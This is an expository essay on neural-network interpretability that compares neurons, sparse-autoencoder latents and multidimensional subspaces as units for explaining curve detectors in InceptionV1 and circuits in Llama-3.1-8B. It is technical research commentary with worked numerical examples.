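*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its response fades as the curve turns away from it. Simple drawings of curves could raise a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour, brightness and texture made little difference. For one of the neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted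 for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to curves too subtle to notice by eye and to occasional misfires.

The ten neurons cover the orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons help to fill these gaps. Each responds to curves at two very different orientations, so they are natural candidates for superposition.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on the part of mixed3b where the curve neurons are concentrated. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations between those of the known neurons. One double curve neuron split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two orientations and one for both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the latent for both orientations fell and those of the other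 two rose, which suggests that the combined latent was an error of the SAE. Gorton offers these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

Fel and colleagues then found that one block of a block-sparse featurizer was active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activation traces a single closed loop. They conclude that the neurons and the latents both give a fragmented view of one continuous feature.

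### The harmonics of the curve block

The block had 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. To see how it used them, Fel and colleagues wrote its contribution at orientation $\theta$ as a sum of waves around an average:

$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{k} \left(u_k \cos k\theta + v_k \sin k\theta\right)$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed vectors that span a plane. The term for $k$, the $k$-th harmonic, goes around its plane $k$ times while the curve turns once. The first harmonic gives each orientation its own point. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance.

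Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain why the responses of some curve neurons in InceptionV1 repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. A neuron that followed $\cos 2\theta$ alone would respond equally to a curve and its upside-down copy. Adding the first harmonic gives intermediate cases. For example, $\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta$ is 3 at 0 degrees, −2 at 90 and 1 at 180, so after a ReLU the neuron would respond strongly at 0 degrees and weakly at 180. Cammarata and colleagues had observed such weak "echoes" in the curve neurons of two earlier layers. Information in this network flows only forwards, so those layers would need a second harmonic of their own for the same explanation to apply.

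The ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes, but they fit the same scheme. The sum $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$ is 3 at 0 degrees, 1.37 at 30 degrees and zero at 45 degrees, and it never rises above 0.06 beyond that. A single direction in the block can therefore act as a detector for a narrow range of orientations. With the first harmonic alone, it would respond over half the circle.

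Any response to a rotating curve, even random noise, can be written as a sum of harmonics. Fel and colleagues therefore passed two artificial inputs through the same block for comparison. One contained only the first harmonic of the network's response, and the other contained that harmonic plus noise with as much variance as the rest of the response.

| Response | First harmonic | Second | Third | Fourth |
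|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First harmonic and noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Network's response before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Identical bell curves (calculated) | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The second and third harmonics are hundreds of times larger than noise would produce. The block could not have created them either, because it is active at every orientation. This makes its output a linear function of its input, and a linear function cannot add new frequencies.

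However, the baseline does not rule out a set of separate detectors. The last row of the table shows the shares expected if every neuron had the same bell-shaped response, centred on its own preferred orientation. The variance in harmonic $k$ is then proportional to $e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the bell's standard deviation in radians, regardless of the number of neurons or their spacing. A standard deviation of 20 degrees gives shares close to those in the network's own response. It also puts the response to a curve 45 degrees off at 8% of the peak, which is consistent with Cammarata and colleagues' observation that some curves about 45 degrees off leave a neuron near its threshold.

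Fel and colleagues describe the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. But any family of neurons with narrow responses would produce these harmonics, so they are not evidence that the network treats orientation as one variable.

### Fragments or working parts

The case for calling SAE latents fragments is fairly strong, because how finely they divide the circle depends on the dictionary size and sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses. Neurons are different because their number is part of the network's architecture, and each has its own incoming weights and ReLU.

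*Curve Circuits* (2021) works out the curve-detection algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and implements it in a small hand-built network. That network's neurons respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's curve detectors do, across a range of orientations and radii. The neuron-level account was therefore detailed enough to rebuild the detectors. It is also fairly short, because the ten detectors work in roughly the same way and differ mainly in orientation.

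The neurons therefore produce the loop, and the block describes what they represent together. As with the weekday circle, determining whether later layers treat orientation as a single quantity would take interventions or an analysis of the weights that read from the loop, but Fel and colleagues call their work on InceptionV1 and DINOv3 "purely statistical".

### Neurons against learned directions

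Two other comparisons favour learned directions over neurons. Colin and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested how easily people could see what a unit's activating images have in common. In three experiments, people found learned directions in a vision model easier to interpret than neurons, especially in deep layers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared SAE latents with neurons as units for studying factual knowledge in language models. The latents had more influence on whether a model stated a fact, and removing them erased private information more effectively.

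The second result depends partly on what counts as one unit. Removing one neuron changes a single coordinate, but removing one latent changes many, because a latent's direction usually combines many neurons. Both studies give evidence that single neurons are often poor labels for content, but neither included multidimensional units, so they do not show whether a plane would do better than a direction.

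### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues make the strongest case for neurons. They asked how few units are enough to reproduce a behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the difference between the two logits measures how strongly it does. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each unit at each token position contributes to the difference, using 300 pairs of sentences in which the subject is singular in one and plural in the other.
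2. Select the units with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. Set all the other units to their average activations and measure how much of the difference remains on 40 new pairs. This share is the circuit's faithfulness, and the ideal is 1.
4. Set only the circuit's units to their averages and measure what remains. This is called completeness, and the ideal is 0.

Suppose the difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every unit is set to its average. A circuit that preserves a difference of 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. If setting the circuit's units to their averages leaves a difference of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

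The result depends on how the first step estimates contributions. The standard method, integrated gradients, changes a unit's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the effect on the output. This method still required somewhat fewer SAE latents than neurons.

Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as constants for each input and needs only one backward pass through the network. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the activation, and RelP also corrects for the double-counting this causes. If the readings are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each reading by its gradient credits each with 12, or 24 in total. RelP halves each credit to 6.

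With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. The SAEs came from a public collection and had eight times as many latents as the layers have dimensions. Their reconstruction error could also count as a unit if it scored highly enough. Results were similar for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and increasing the number of latents for Gemma-2-2B from about 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference.

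Neurons also have practical advantages. They require no additional training, and they leave no reconstruction error because they are part of the model.

But a small circuit is not necessarily easy to understand. One neuron in the agreement circuit takes negative values for plural subjects in English and positive values for what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

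Arora and colleagues say that full circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. A group of neurons spans a subspace, so grouping them would again make the units of analysis multidimensional, though the axes would be the network's own neurons.

The agreement test does not compare neurons with subspaces directly. It has no block-sparse baseline, and a single direction can represent the two-way distinction between singular and plural nouns. Calendar arithmetic or character counting would be a better test, because the features proposed for those tasks need several coordinates.

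Training can also make neurons better units of analysis. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained so that most weights are zero. Their circuits consist of individual neurons and attention channels and are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. Such models are extremely expensive to train, and the researchers think it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. The result shows what neurons can be like under a constraint that ordinary models do not have.

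### Tracing a computation and describing its content

Neurons and a plane can both be the right unit of analysis. Suppose a layer represents an angle $\theta$ as a point on a unit circle, and four ReLU neurons take as input the point's projections onto the directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When $\theta$ is 30 degrees, their activations are 0.87, 0.50, 0 and 0. Subtracting the third activation from the first gives $\cos\theta$, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives $\sin\theta$.

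No single neuron represents the angle. The first is inactive over half the circle, and where it is active, it has the same activation at 30 degrees as at −30. We need the plane to describe what the four neurons represent.

We need to know what each neuron computes to predict what happens when part of the network fails. Without the first neuron, a later layer that uses these subtractions would read an angle of 30 degrees as 90, but would still read 200 degrees correctly. This difference comes from where each ReLU switches off, which can't be determined from the plane alone.

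Llama-3.1-8B may use both neurons and subspaces to do addition. Arora and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned version on 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose contribution to the output depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each digit. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 ranked a random problem with such a sum above a random other problem 99.9% of the time. As a check, they also searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. They found clear results only for 2 and 5, which divide 10, with one neuron each. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the scores stayed near chance.

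These last-digit neurons are in layers 19 to 31, after the 28 neurons in layer 18 that write the sum onto circles. This order suggests, but doesn't by itself prove, that the model first places the sum on a circle with a period of 10 and then uses separate neurons to detect positions on it. If so, the plane containing that circle describes what passes between the layers, while neurons carry out the steps before and after.

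The best unit for tracing also depends on the part of the network. Neurons suit MLPs, but attention heads act on whole vectors. For example, attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku twist the curve that represents character count.

### Regions and weights as alternatives

Some researchers think that none of these units is fundamental. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose dividing activation space into regions. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off, and all the inputs with the same on/off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, where the network computes a single linear function. The four neurons in the example divide the plane into four quadrants, and in each quadrant later layers receive a different linear function of the point.

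Unlike a list of directions, this description captures the nonlinearity exactly. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each neuron, so a layer of 512 neurons has up to $2^{512}$. Researchers would have to group similar regions to use them. Llama's neurons use a smooth function instead of a ReLU, so the boundaries between its regions are not sharp.

Another proposal, which Fel and colleagues also mention, is to divide the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) looks for components that add up to the network's original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. In the example, one component might contain all the weights into and out of the four neurons. It would include both the neurons and the plane they read, so there would be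 no need to choose between them. The paper tests the method on small networks whose mechanisms were already known.

Researchers study weights because features found in activations need not be the basic steps of a computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue this in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (2025). Activations reflect the structure of both the data and the network, and a method that uses only activations cannot separate the two. A feature can therefore be easy to read and compact to describe without matching any operation the network performs. The month circle in Llama-3.1-8B is partly like this, because it represents the starting month but the model does not add by moving around it.
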